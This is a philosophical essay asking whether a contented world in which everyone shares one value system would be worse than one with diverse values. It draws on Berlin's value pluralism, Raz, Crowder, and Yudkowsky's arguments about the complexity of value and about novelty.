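# Whether Diversity of Values Is Itself a Human Value That Successors Must Preserve

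## The question: would a contented world with one set of values be a loss?

Diversity of values, or moral diversity, means that people care about different things for their own sake. For example, one person may put loyalty to family above nearly everything, while another would give up a family for the truth. People usually defend this variety as useful. Philosophers have written much less about whether it would be worth having even if it brought nothing else. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2022) surveyed work on the value of biological and social diversity and knew of none that had addressed this question for moral diversity.

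Suppose that in the future everyone values the same things for their own sake and weighs them the same way. Their lives are good and very different from one another. Some people dive for a living and others prove theorems, they speak hundreds of languages, and a northern fishing village has little in common with a city on the equator. People get what they value. Nobody forced them to agree, and nobody minds that they do. What, if anything, is missing from this shared-values world?

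The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) that a contented world with one set of values would be a loss. He starts from a draft by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen on the benefits of moral diversity. Society reaches more of its goals when some people care intensely about curing cancer and others about homelessness. A few unusual moral visions, such as that of the first abolitionists, turn out to be advances. People also do better when they can adopt priorities that suit their temperament. Schwitzgebel goes further and argues that moral diversity is good apart from these benefits. Someone who accepts only Bailey and Nguyen's reasons would see no loss in a world of shared values if its people got the same benefits another way.

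The stipulation "nobody forced them" is there because a reader who recoils from the shared-values world may be imagining that its uniformity is enforced. Holden Karnofsky observes in *Visualizing Utopia* that descriptions of ideal societies tend to come out homogeneous, and that this "ends up sounding totalitarian". The stipulation "nobody minds" means that the shared values cannot include a wish for other people to hold different values, because the world would frustrate that wish. The inhabitants therefore lack nothing by their own standards, and anyone who thinks their world worse is judging it from outside.

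### Wanting a thing for its own sake

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone who wants chocolate pockets their car keys so they can drive to the shop. If they then hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, they take the keys out again. The keys have instrumental value, which means they are valued for what they lead to. A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake and not only for what it leads to.

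In Yudkowsky's other example, a man's sister has pneumonia. Her probability of surviving is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. If her survival is scored as 1 and her death as 0, giving her the drug has an expected value of 0.9, and withholding it has an expected value of 0.3. Penicillin has no score of its own and matters only because it changes her chance of surviving. If her brother came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it to her, but he would want her to live exactly as much as before.

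Philosophers more often say "intrinsic" or "final" value where Yudkowsky says "terminal", and some distinguish intrinsic from final value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explain in *A Distinction in Value* (1999) that a thing has intrinsic value in the strict sense if its value depends only on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. Napoleon's hat, for example, might be worth keeping for its own sake, but only because it was Napoleon's. The distinction matters little for diversity because, as Baum and Owe point out, a group's diversity depends only on its members.

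We can test diversity of values the same way as the keys, by taking away the discoveries, the insurance against error and whatever else it brings, and seeing whether we still want it. People can easily get the result wrong. Lukas Gloor (2015) warns in *Means and Ends* that people can mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one when the two reliably go together. Differences in values have always come with argument, invention and unfamiliar ways of living, so someone who feels that the shared-values world is poorer might be attached to those instead. The test case is artificial because it tries to hold these other things fixed.

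Any such loss would also be odd, because it need not leave any individual worse off. Only a group can be diverse. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, compares diversity in this respect to equality, which is also a feature of a whole population rather than of any one person's experience.

### Four things called pluralism

"Pluralism" and "diversity" cover at least four different things, and the shared-values world lacks only one of them.

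Value pluralism is the thesis that there are several basic goods which cannot be reduced to one. Monists hold that there is a single ultimate value, such as pleasure, and that friendship or knowledge matter only as contributions to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) stresses that pluralism is a claim about what value is like, and that it does not make all value systems equally true. Pluralism also implies nothing about how many value systems people hold. A whole population could share one value system with forty basic goods in it, or each person could be devoted to a different single good.

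Diversity of lives is variety in what people do and experience. In *Universalism and the Problem of Aesthetic Diversity*, Alex King uses the example of people who drink coffee but not tea, and others who drink tea but not coffee, to show that people can differ without disagreeing. Both groups may well value the same thing, a pleasant hot drink.

Diversity of values means that people hold different value systems, which need not involve disagreement. King notes that a physicist may think highly of some work in physics and a chemist of some work in chemistry without either contradicting the other. Two people do disagree when one believes that coffee is better than tea and the other believes that it is not. Values work much the same way. Two people can devote their lives to different goods while agreeing that both are good, or each can think the other is wrong. Parental love complicates the test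 case of a world with shared values, because a mother there loves her own children in a way she doesn't love her neighbour's, and the neighbour does the reverse. The test case has to count this as one value held from two positions, because otherwise no population of parents could share a value system.

Political pluralism concerns how far a government may limit people's freedom to act on their values. Isaiah Berlin and others base it on value pluralism, but someone can defend toleration without accepting value pluralism. Toleration also doesn't guarantee variety, since the shared-values world could have a fully tolerant constitution and still have no dissenters to protect.

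### Which two worlds to compare

If lives can be alike or varied, and values the same or different, there are four combinations.

| | Everyone holds the same value system | People hold different value systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lives are alike** | Contented copies of one person | Monks who keep identical hours, one for God, one for the discipline, one for the company |
| **Lives are varied** | The shared-values world | The mixed-values world |

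The monks are only an approximation, since what a person values affects how their day feels to them. The question concerns the bottom row. Lives in the mixed-values world are just as good and just as varied as in the shared-values world, and the only difference is that people hold different value systems. If the mixed-values world is better, it must be because people's values differ.

Most of the well-known examples don't isolate diversity of values. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), William MacAskill compares a world called Variety, full of excellent lives of which hardly any two are much alike, with Homogeneity, where the same number of people are all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. Many readers prefer Variety. But MacAskill describes its people as differing in physical form, personality, interests, talents and accomplishments, and they could differ in all these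 ways while sharing one set of values. So someone could be horrified by Homogeneity and still think a world with shared values is perfect.

Livermore's case, Copied Colonies, has the same limit. A spacefaring society can either settle many star systems with ships whose founders all come from one set of a million embryos, split repeatedly, or settle fewer systems with a genetically unique population on each ship. The copied founders could still hold any number of value systems, but every ship would carry roughly the same assortment. The case therefore tests whether repetition is bad, as does Baum and Owe's imagined genie, which could fill the cosmos with endless repeats of whatever arrangement yields the most wellbeing.

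Other examples come closer to the question. Alexander Nehamas imagines everyone loving the same works of art, and finds the prospect desolate. But this is uniformity of taste, and people who agree on how much beauty matters can still love different paintings. Schwitzgebel asks what one would hope for on a planet that nobody on Earth will ever see, and ends by asking whether its inhabitants should all share "the same values and ideas". The diverse version of the planet also has an enormous variety of projects and forms of life, which may be why a reader prefers it. Baum and Owe come closest. They imagine that the only survivors in the universe are three people sealed in a capsule, and say they would favour three with diverse moral views, provided their lives went equally well. They give the case one sentence, and add that moral diversity may not count for much in a capsule.

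Schwitzgebel would probably object to the bottom row itself, on the grounds that a philosophy professor, a civil rights lawyer, an athlete and a farmer will value different things, so their lives can't cleanly differ while their values stay the same. This objection has some force. A farmer who cares about rain only for the sake of the crop differs from the athlete in instrumental values, which is no problem for the test case. But thirty years of farming may well leave a person loving the land for its own sake. If that always happens, the shared-values world can exist only in an impure form, with lives a little less varied than in the mixed-values world, and a preference for the mixed-values world would be weaker evidence about values. It would still be some evidence, since people with very different occupations do sometimes share a religion and rank its goods in much the same order.

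### How much difference, and of what kind

The shared-values world has no diversity of values. The mixed-values world could have a little or a great deal, and "more diverse" can mean several things. In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) found that ecologists, economists and others use the word with the same three components. These are variety, or how many types there are; balance, or how evenly the population is spread over them; and disparity, or how different the types are from one another. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, because the beetles have more variety but less disparity.

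One common measure combines all three. For every pair of types, multiply the two shares of the population by the distance between the types, where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common, and add up the results. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, works out the case of three equally common types that have nothing in common, which gives 1/3. Applied to invented populations and their value systems, the same sum gives:

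| Value systems in the population | Shares | Distance between any two | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 100% | none | 0 |
| Two | 50% each | 1 | 0.250 |
| Three | 33.3% each | 1 | 0.333 |
| Three | 90%, 5%, 5% | 1 | 0.093 |
| Ten | 10% each | 0.1 | 0.045 |

Ten sects that differ over details score far lower than two peoples with no values in common. A world with one dominant creed and two small minorities also scores low, but someone who cares mainly that each outlook has some adherents may think that world has most of what matters.

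These figures are only as reliable as the distances used to calculate them, and there is no agreed way to measure distances between values. Stirling doubts that any single index could combine the components in a uniquely robust way, and the weight given to each is a judgement. Van Dam raises a further problem, which can be illustrated with values. Suppose three groups have three basic commitments each, and any two groups have exactly one in common. All three groups might share the same commitment, say honesty, or each pair might share a different one, with none common to all. The measure gives 4/15 in both cases. But the population has seven distinct commitments in the first case and only six in the second, and van Dam's own measure accordingly rates the first as more diverse. So some agreement across a whole population need not reduce variety. This matters to anyone who wants people to differ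 in their values but to agree that, for instance, cruelty is wrong.

### Three claims, and who the successors are

The view that diversity of values is itself a human value that successors must preserve combines three claims. The first is that people value this diversity for its own sake. The second is that it is good in itself, regardless of who wants it. The third is that successors have a duty to preserve it.

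People could value diversity for its own sake without it being good for its own sake. They have valued many things that way, including revenge, that may not deserve it. Diversity could also be good for its own sake even if most people have failed to notice. In practice people confuse the two claims, partly because of how the arguments work. Schwitzgebel knows of only one way to establish that diversity is good for its own sake, which is to use thought experiments to show readers that they already accept it, and then answer objections. This is first of all evidence about what readers value. To conclude from it that diversity is good, we also need a premise about how far such intuitions can be trusted.

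Even if diversity of values is good for its own sake, it doesn't follow that successors have a duty to preserve it. Baum and Owe both believe that many kinds of diversity are good for their own sake, but they give that good little weight. One of them would let it decide only between options that were equal in every other respect. Successors who followed that rule could let diversity of values disappear whenever keeping it meant losing anything else of value. Successors could also have a duty to preserve diversity even if it had no intrinsic value, for example if a mixture of value systems were the best protection against a moral mistake that nobody had yet noticed.

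Successors are whoever or whatever shapes the future after present humans. The simplest case is later generations of people, whose values may differ from their ancestors' through ordinary change or by someone's design. In Copied Colonies, robots raise the first generation, and Livermore stipulates that the colonists' inclinations, education and experience leave them unbothered by the near-copies of themselves elsewhere.

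People could also be altered. Baum and Owe discuss an "assimilation machine", imagined by Neil Levy in 2002, that painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority. They may be better off afterwards, but the minority culture is gone.

Artificial minds are the remaining candidates. MacAskill's Forethought paper considers a future civilisation that could search for the digital mind design that produces the most welfare from a given amount of resources, then run enormous numbers of perfect copies. People usually come to share values through upbringing, persuasion or pressure, which take time and leave some unconvinced. Exact copies of one mind would share the same values from the moment they started running.

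## From many goods to many value systems: the argument that starts with Isaiah Berlin

One well-known case for wanting people to hold different values starts from a claim about goods. Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas at Oxford, held that many things are worth pursuing for their own sake, that they conflict, and that no scheme can reconcile them all. He set this out in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* and thirty years later in *On the Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address printed in The New York Review of Books. His claim is a form of value pluralism, and it could be true whether people hold one value system or many. Other philosophers have supplied most of the steps from Berlin's claim to the conclusion that people should hold different values. Their argument makes a good case for varied lives, but it needs a further premise to show that people who lead different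 lives should also differ in their values.

### Berlin's claim about goods

Berlin calls the opposing view monism. His monist thinks that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. This is broader than belief in a single ultimate value, and it implies that a perfect society is possible in principle. Berlin says that reading Machiavelli shook his own faith in this view. Machiavelli wanted to restore something like the Roman Republic, which needed resourceful rulers and proud, patriotic citizens, and he remarked that people who lived by Christian humility would be trampled on. He did not condemn the Christian virtues, but he thought that people had to choose between them and the virtues such a republic needed.

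Most of Berlin's examples come from politics. Complete liberty for the strong is incompatible with a decent life for the weak, so a society that wants both liberty and equality has to give up some of each. Strict justice can rule out mercy. The same conflicts arise within one person, and they don't imply that one of the values is false. Berlin also thought the conflicts came from the concepts themselves, not just from a shortage of time or money. He argued that anyone who promises a world where justice and mercy never conflict no longer means by those words what we mean.

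A monist could admit that goods compete and still offer a formula for settling every case. The political theorist George Crowder (2017), in *The Philosophy of History*, therefore treats incommensurability, the idea that the basic goods have no common measure, as the heart of Berlin's view. The entry on Berlin in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of this claim. In the weak version, we can't put numbers on justice and loyalty, but one always outranks the other. In the moderate version, neither always outranks the other, but people can compare them in a particular case. In the radical version, nobody can compare them at all, so a person who has to choose just picks one.

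According to the entry, it is unclear whether Berlin held the moderate or the radical version. But in *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994), he and the moral philosopher Bernard Williams chose the moderate one. They call it obviously true that reason does not require one value to prevail in every case, and obviously false that reason can't guide the choice in any particular case. Reasonable people can discuss whether loyalty matters more than justice in a given situation, and they may well agree.

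Whole lives can be incommensurable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* mentions the choice between studying law and studying philosophy, where neither may seem better but they don't seem equally good either. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, gave a test for such cases in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make it the better choice, so if the higher salary doesn't make law better, the two were not equal.

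Berlin thought that the goods people can pursue are many but finite, and that other humans must be able to understand them. He imagined people who worship trees only because trees are made of wood, and said he would not know what they meant. He also allowed no compromise over slavery or torture for pleasure.

### The steps from goods to value systems

Williams moved from goods to societies in his introduction to Berlin's *Concepts and Categories* (1978). If there are many genuine values, he argued, then the closer a society comes to having only one, the more genuine values it neglects or suppresses, and to that extent more must be better. Crowder at first rejected arguments of this kind. In 1994 he denied that pluralism supports diversity, which was one of the claims Berlin and Williams were answering in their joint paper. He later changed his mind, and in *Liberalism and Value Pluralism*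 (2002) he derived from pluralism a duty to promote a diversity of goods. Raz added that no single life can combine certain virtues. If we join these points and aim them at the shared-values world, we get an argument like this:

1. There are many genuine goods, and they have no common measure.
2. Nobody can realise all of them together.
3. A society that recognises fewer goods neglects more of what is valuable.
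4. So we have a duty to promote as wide a range of goods as we can.
5. No single life has room for all of them, so people must lead different lives.
6. People who lead such different lives must hold different value systems.
7. So a world where people hold different value systems is better than one where everybody shares the same one.

Value systems don't appear until the sixth line. Everything before it concerns goods and lives.

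### Counting the goods that a society neglects

Crowder knows of no argument that conclusively establishes the first premise. With more experience and reflection, we may yet see how all the goods fit together. He thinks pluralism is the safer bet, because more than two thousand years of Western philosophy have produced no convincing formula, and because people feel a loss even after choosing as well as they could. If a rule settled these choices, he argues, we could follow it without regret. I don't think regret is strong evidence for pluralism. A monist might point out that a lifeboat captain who can save either five swimmers or one will save the five and grieve for the one, although the same good was at stake on both sides. The long failure to find a formula is better evidence, and it makes the premise plausible enough to grant.

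Whether goods exclude one another depends partly on whether they have to fit into one life, one society or many societies. Crowder's example is single and married life, which one person can't have at once, though any village has both. Some goods may be harder to fit into one society. Berlin takes up the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico's idea that only the Homeric Greeks, a cruel master class, could have created the *Iliad*, and that this kind of creation became impossible once their vision of the world changed. But a large future could contain many societies, so a good that has no place in one might still exist in another.

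Williams's argument sounds like a case for many value systems, but it counts goods. Suppose, for illustration, that there are exactly twelve:

| Population | Value systems | Goods that somebody values | Goods neglected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone values all twelve, with the same weights | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Everyone values the same three, with the same weights | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Four groups value the same five, with different weights | 4 | 5 | 7 |
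| Twelve groups each value a different one | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Williams's warning applies to the population that values only three goods. But a world where everyone shares the same values could value all twelve goods and neglect none, while the population with four value systems neglects seven.

A population can value a good without anyone pursuing it. Suppose a thousand islanders all think exploration slightly more important than contemplation, and each takes up whichever they think matters more. The island will have a thousand explorers and no monks. A population with mixed values would avoid this without planning. But people who share their values can avoid it too if they pay attention to what others are doing, because anyone who cares about both goods can see that the island's first monk would add far more than its thousandth explorer.

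The duty to promote many goods raises a different difficulty, because "more is better" seems to require adding up things that have no common measure. We can avoid adding them up if one society has at least as much justice and mercy as another and also has music, which the other lacks. We can then prefer the first society without weighing one good against another. We can't do this when each society has something the other lacks. Courage and glory are not worth less than humility, peace and kindness just because there are fewer of them. If Berlin is right that goods conflict, adding one will often mean having less of another, so we will seldom be able to make the easy comparison.

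Crowder objected early on that, for a pluralist, diversity is only one value among others. Berlin and Williams agreed but saw no problem, because someone can argue that variety is important without claiming that it overrides everything else. They added that a pluralist who did treat variety as overriding would begin to contradict pluralism. So the duty in the fourth premise can be at most one consideration to weigh against others.

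The duty is also to promote goods. In his later work, Crowder holds that pluralists should put the diversity of goods ahead of the diversity of cultures or of ideas about how to live, and that there should be a variety of goods within each group as well as between groups. Beata Polanowska-Sygulska reports in *Diversity and Decency* that he has even argued that a single uniform law may produce more of this diversity than many local legal systems. If ten provinces each enforce their own creed, a person born in any of them has one way to live, but under one tolerant law they might have ten. Polanowska-Sygulska grants that Crowder may be right about this, although she says it was not her concern. If the duty is to secure a wide range of goods, people who all shared the same values would fulfil it by securing those goods.

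### The monk and the explorer

The best step in the argument is Raz's point that some virtues exclude one another. A monk needs stillness, obedience and detachment, while an explorer needs daring, restlessness and a taste for risk. One person would struggle to be both, partly for lack of time but mainly because the habits that make a good monk make a poor explorer. The world can therefore contain both kinds of excellence only if at least two people live very differently. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Raz in the London Review of Books, describes the resulting view as one on which many incompatible ways of life are good in their own terms.

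In the shared-values world, the monk and the explorer both believe that contemplation and discovery are great goods, that neither always comes first, and that people should give themselves wholly to whatever calling suits them. He gets up at three to pray, and she maps an ice shelf. In the mixed-values world, they spend their days in exactly the same way and their lives go equally well, but he cares far more about closeness to God than about knowledge, and her priorities are the reverse.

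We can't tell which world they are in from their daily lives, but we could ask them about a distant island where neither has a stake. The island has enough money to repair a monastery or fit out a ship, but not both. In the shared-values world, they would weigh the options the same way and, given the same facts, reach the same answer. They might both choose the monastery because its roof is about to fall in, and both regret not fitting out the ship. In the mixed-values world, he would probably choose the monastery and she would choose the ship. We ask about a distant island because in either world the monk may be especially attached to his own monastery, just as parents who share a value system each love their own children most.

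So one shared value system can recognise every good and let people divide the work of realising them. The monk can spend his life on contemplation without thinking it the highest good. The shared-values world also leaves people's options open, so the monk could have gone to sea instead. This matters because, according to Nagel, Raz thinks that a way of life is worth much more when the person living it has freely accepted it and had others available.

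A defender of the sixth premise might reply that a monk who thinks exploration just as worthwhile isn't a proper monk. Some religious lives depend on the conviction that worldly striving is vanity, and he cannot hold it. Raz himself believed that some virtues dispose people to be intolerant of other people's virtues. *Toleration and the character of pluralism* presents him as holding that toleration is the most we can expect of such rivals when they share a society.

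This reply is right about some lives, and a world of shared values would lack them. But it covers only lives that include a low opinion of other lives, and there is no reason to think that every monk despises explorers. Also, if exploration is a great good, the monk who thinks it worthless is mistaken, and the pluralist would be asking the world to keep his mistake for the sake of the devotion that goes with it. A monk who gives contemplation more weight, but admits that exploration is also good, need not be mistaken. But then we need some reason to think that his devotion depends on weighing the two goods differently from the explorer, and not just on having a different calling.

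### Whether everyone could settle on one ranking

Even if the monk and the explorer rank goods differently and neither is wrong, it doesn't follow that the world should contain both rankings. When several answers are acceptable, it is also acceptable for everyone to give the same one.

John Gray, a political philosopher who wrote a book on Berlin, drew a similar conclusion about politics. He accepts value pluralism and thinks it undermines liberalism's claim to be right for every society. If no formula puts liberty first, a society that ranks order or piety above it is not necessarily mistaken. Gray was writing about liberalism, but his reasoning also applies to diversity. A population could understand that variety is one of the goods and still rank it low, without making any mistake that a pluralist could point to.

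Others object to the derivation without sharing Gray's politics. Richard Arneson, in *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism*, rejects the idea that incommensurable values give us a reason to tolerate diverse ways of life. Daniel Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, more cautiously lists radically different but equally permissible moralities within one society as a possible implication of pluralism. Even if pluralism does imply this, the argument needs a stronger claim than that these moralities are permissible.

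Crowder has tried to answer Gray. In *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism* he argues that pluralists should value community but also be ready to question its traditions, and that pluralism favours personal autonomy. If people who think for themselves tend to reach different rankings, this would make uniformity unlikely but not bad, since autonomous people might also agree. According to the Stanford entry on Berlin, which cites his *Isaiah Berlin in the Twenty-First Century* (2025) among other works, Crowder now makes the narrower claim that pluralism justifies liberalism only under the historical conditions of modernity. We don't know whether remote successors would live under anything like those conditions.

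People who share a ranking of values don't have to believe, falsely, that it is the only correct one. Anyone who thinks reason requires a rule such as "justice always beats loyalty" has misunderstood pluralism, but people can share values without such a rule. They can share a sense of when justice matters more and when loyalty does, which is the kind of agreement that Berlin and Williams thought possible. Even on the radical version of pluralism, where people choose between values without reasons, they could all choose the same way because they had the same upbringing.

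Crowder suggests that such agreement would not last. He predicts that a final stage of history in which everyone recognised that goods are plural and incommensurable would be full of disputes about how to resolve conflicts between those goods. That seems likely of people as we know them, but it depends on conflicts between goods turning into conflicts between people. Berlin's examples of a single person torn between justice and mercy show that goods can conflict without people disagreeing. A whole population could be torn in the same way and all make the same choice.

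### What Berlin thought of a society with the same goals

In his New York Review of Books address, Berlin said that in a society where everyone accepts the same goals, "problems can only be of means, all soluble by technological methods", and people's moral, spiritual and aesthetic imagination would fall silent. He had opened *Two Concepts of Liberty* with much the same thought, that once people agree on ends, only technical questions remain.

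On Berlin's own view of goods, agreement on ends would not leave only technical problems. People who all accept justice and mercy as goals still have to decide what to do when they can't have both, and no engineer can tell them. Only technical problems would remain if there were just one end, if the ends never conflicted, or if a formula settled every conflict, but Berlin denied all three about the ends that humans actually have. He describes a world without hard choices, whereas a world with shared values could still have them, along with the regret that follows. Its people would need moral imagination as much as we do, except in dealing with one another's differences.

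Berlin admired the capacity to enter into an outlook remote from one's own, to see how a person could live by it and be fully human, and to learn something from it. He thought we do this when we read Plato or the novels of medieval Japan. People in a world where everyone shared the same values could still read these works, but nobody alive would have a remote outlook for them to enter into. Exercising this capacity with living people therefore seems to be a good that needs different value systems as well as different lives. Vico's claim about the *Iliad* would supply another example, provided that only people who put glory above mercy could have made such a poem.

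If there are enough goods of this kind, the argument that starts with Berlin would give us an instrumental reason to want people's values to differ. To value the variety of value systems for its own sake, a pluralist has to count it as another basic good. Berlin and Williams allow this, since they see nothing inconsistent in a pluralist who urges the importance of variety. But the existence of many other goods is not a reason to think that variety is one of them.

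## Complexity of value and the wish for novelty

A pluralist who values the variety of value systems for its own sake adds it to an already long list of goods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, argues that no short rule could replace the list, and that a future shaped by a mind lacking one important item might be worth almost nothing. One of his examples is the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over. A whole population could share this love of novelty, so it differs from a wish for diversity of values, though the two sound similar.

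### How losing one value could ruin a future

Complexity of value is the thesis that human values cannot be summed up in a few simple rules. The Alignment Forum's entry *Complexity of value* puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A short program can print a million sevens, but a program that prints a million random digits has to be about as long as the digits. If the thesis is right, a formula such as "maximise pleasure" is far too short to describe human values. The thesis goes further than value pluralism, because a pluralist could reject it and believe in just three basic goods, each easy to define.

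Fragility of value is the further thesis that losing even a small part of our values could lead to a future most of us would find unacceptable. The entry compares this to dialing a friend's phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like your friend.

Yudkowsky gives three examples in *Value is Fragile* (2009). The first is a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which spends the rest of time replaying a single highly optimised experience. The second wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has found the perfect lover when none exists. The third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. The experience in the first example may be as good as any can be, and its only fault is that it never changes.

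Whether losing one value would make a future this much worse depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things matter, and a future scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on novelty. Its overall worth is 0.9 if the scores are averaged and 0 if they are multiplied. Yudkowsky's examples work only if at least some values combine in a way closer to multiplication, though he allows that losing a value would not always make the future worthless.

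### Why people get bored

In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would do the most damage to the future. He notes that boredom is selective. Nobody gets bored with breathing, but playing one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever would be dreadful, even if the colours changed slightly each time. Roughly, an activity is novel if people can still learn something from it.

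He then asks where the wish for novelty came from. Animals that tried new things sometimes found food or a better route, so natural selection favoured a taste for trying them. But people now want novelty for its own sake, whether or not it helps them reproduce. They enjoy a new puzzle that will never be of any use to them, just as they enjoy sex when they use birth control.

A mind without this history could explore purely as a means to its goal. Yudkowsky imagines one that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it works hard to find better methods. As the improvements get smaller, it spends less time searching and more time making paperclips, always by the best method it knows. It never gets bored, and it makes no mistake by its own standards.

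Yudkowsky thinks the wish for novelty should also not apply to the most abstract activities, just as it does not apply to basic ones like breathing. A conscious chess computer might enjoy every game until it could watch its own program run, and then become bored because it saw only the same few steps repeating. He thinks people would be wrong to become bored in this way with thinking itself, or with valuing conscious minds more than paperclips. They should instead look for novelty in the particular games, theories and friendships that thinking and caring make possible. As he describes it, the wish for novelty is not a wish for new values, so it would not justify taking up lying because honesty had become boring.

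### When exploring stops paying

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a textbook problem in which someone faces a row of levers that give different rewards and doesn't have time to pull them all. The best strategy is to try some and then stick with one. A version that replaces the levers with experiences shows when to stop trying new ones.

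Suppose a mind has one experience a day and scores each from 0 to 100. A new experience is equally likely to get any score. The mind can also repeat any earlier experience for the same score, because it never gets bored. It has 100 days left, and its best experience so far scored 80. Something new will score 50 on average, which is 30 points less than the mind would get today by repeating its best. But the new experience has a one in five chance of beating 80, and if it does, it will score 10 points higher on average. The expected gain is 2 points on each of the remaining 99 days, or 198 points in all, so the mind should try something new.

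If the mind's best experience scored 95, something new would score 45 points lower today on average. It would have a one in twenty chance of being an improvement, and the average improvement would be 2.5 points. The expected gain is 0.125 points a day, or about 12 points over the 99 days. This is less than the 45 points lost, so the mind should stop exploring and relive the same experience for the rest of its time.

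In general, if the best score so far is *b* and there are *n* days left, including today, trying something new lowers today's expected score by *b* − 50 points and raises the expected score on each later day by (100 − *b*)²/200. The loss equals the total gain when *b* = 100√*n*/(√*n* + 1), and above that score repeating the best experience gives a higher expected total.

| Days available | Score at which exploring stops paying | New experiences tried, on average | Share of days spent exploring |
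| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90.9 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

With more time ahead of it, the mind is choosier and explores for longer, but exploration takes up a smaller share of its life.

Now suppose the mind values novelty for its own sake and adds 60 points to any experience it hasn't had before. A new experience is then worth 110 points on average, more than even a perfect repeat, so the mind never stops exploring. With a bonus of only 20 points, it would still switch to repeating experiences, but later. Whether the mind keeps exploring therefore depends on how much it values novelty.

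Yudkowsky and Soares give a larger-scale example in which a superintelligence wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to use. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible cheesecake without eating the same kind twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best kind it had found and eat that forever.

### Whether any capable mind would explore anyway

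Some commenters think Yudkowsky has underrated how useful boredom is. They see it as a basic drive, one that almost any capable agent would have because it helps with almost any goal. One commenter under *In Praise of Boredom* calls it "a universal instrumental value". An agent that keeps looking in the same place searches badly, so a good searcher will act as if it were bored. The same objection appears in a discussion of Yudkowsky's 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, with the added claim that exploring would take a very long time because learning how best to expand through a galaxy, for example, requires enormous experiments.

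This is right about the early phase, which could last many times longer than human history. But in the last row of the table, the mind tries about a thousand new experiences and then repeats one of them for some 999,000 days. A mind that explores only as a means to some other end stops when exploring no longer serves that end, however long that takes. And experiments on how to cross a galaxy wouldn't necessarily make anyone's life more varied.

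The objection is stronger if the world keeps changing. The worked example assumes that an experience that scores 95 today will always score 95. If a mind had rivals, its best methods might keep going out of date, and then it would always benefit from exploring. Yudkowsky mentions a version of this objection in *Value is Fragile*, in which competition would eliminate minds that tolerate repetition. Competition probably would keep a mind inventing, but the mind would only need to invent better ways to compete, and it could do that while the lives it supported were all alike. A mind without serious rivals would not face this pressure.

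A clever mind might see how much humans enjoy discovery and still have no reason to give itself the same taste. Yudkowsky and Soares compare doing so to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors. You already open car doors when you need to get in, so loving it wouldn't help you buy groceries, and you might stay in the car park opening and closing the door instead.

### People who are happy to repeat themselves

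In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or just his own. Hanson wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. They may want a new car every year, but they want it for status and don't expect to learn anything from it.

Yudkowsky's defenders answered that such lives only look repetitive from a distance. The people Hanson had in mind don't eat the same meal every day or see the same film each time they go to the cinema. Another commenter pointed out that some people happily play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times, while others always need the latest Final Fantasy. Perhaps the Mario Kart players notice finer details, or enjoy the variety of playing against friends. But as someone else objected, "novelty" doesn't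 mean much if it covers watching the same film again, and the claim that people love novelty could then hardly be false.

A better test removes the feeling of boredom. In the Forethought paper, MacAskill imagines that you will live for an extraordinarily long time, never feeling bored, and can either relive the best possible experience endlessly or have a wide variety of wonderful ones. He thinks most people would clearly choose variety. This is a prediction, not a survey result, but it is plausible. Hanson's contented winners might well agree, since forty years of winning is very different from reliving one win for forty years. If they do, they care about variety itself and not only about avoiding boredom, though the choice concerns only variety within their own lives.

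Hanson is probably right that people differ in how much novelty they want, and this is a small difference in values. The commenter who brought up Mario Kart asked whether players who crave novelty should get the same resources as players who don't, given that they would use theirs up much faster. People in a world of shared values would need a common answer. They could agree, for instance, that everyone should have as much novelty as suits them.

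### How easily repetition could be ruled out

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questions whether human value is fragile in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019). MacAskill cites her as doubting that it would be hard to specify something better than endless repetition, but her argument is broader. She notes that the usual examples leave out a whole value, such as boredom or consciousness, much as someone describing a face might forget the nostrils. Machine-learning systems produce very convincing faces by learning from many examples, and she expects that a system that learned about human flourishing this way would come much closer to capturing it than a hand-written list. Even a list might come close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years. She adds that unless an AI takes over suddenly, people will have time to correct its mistakes.

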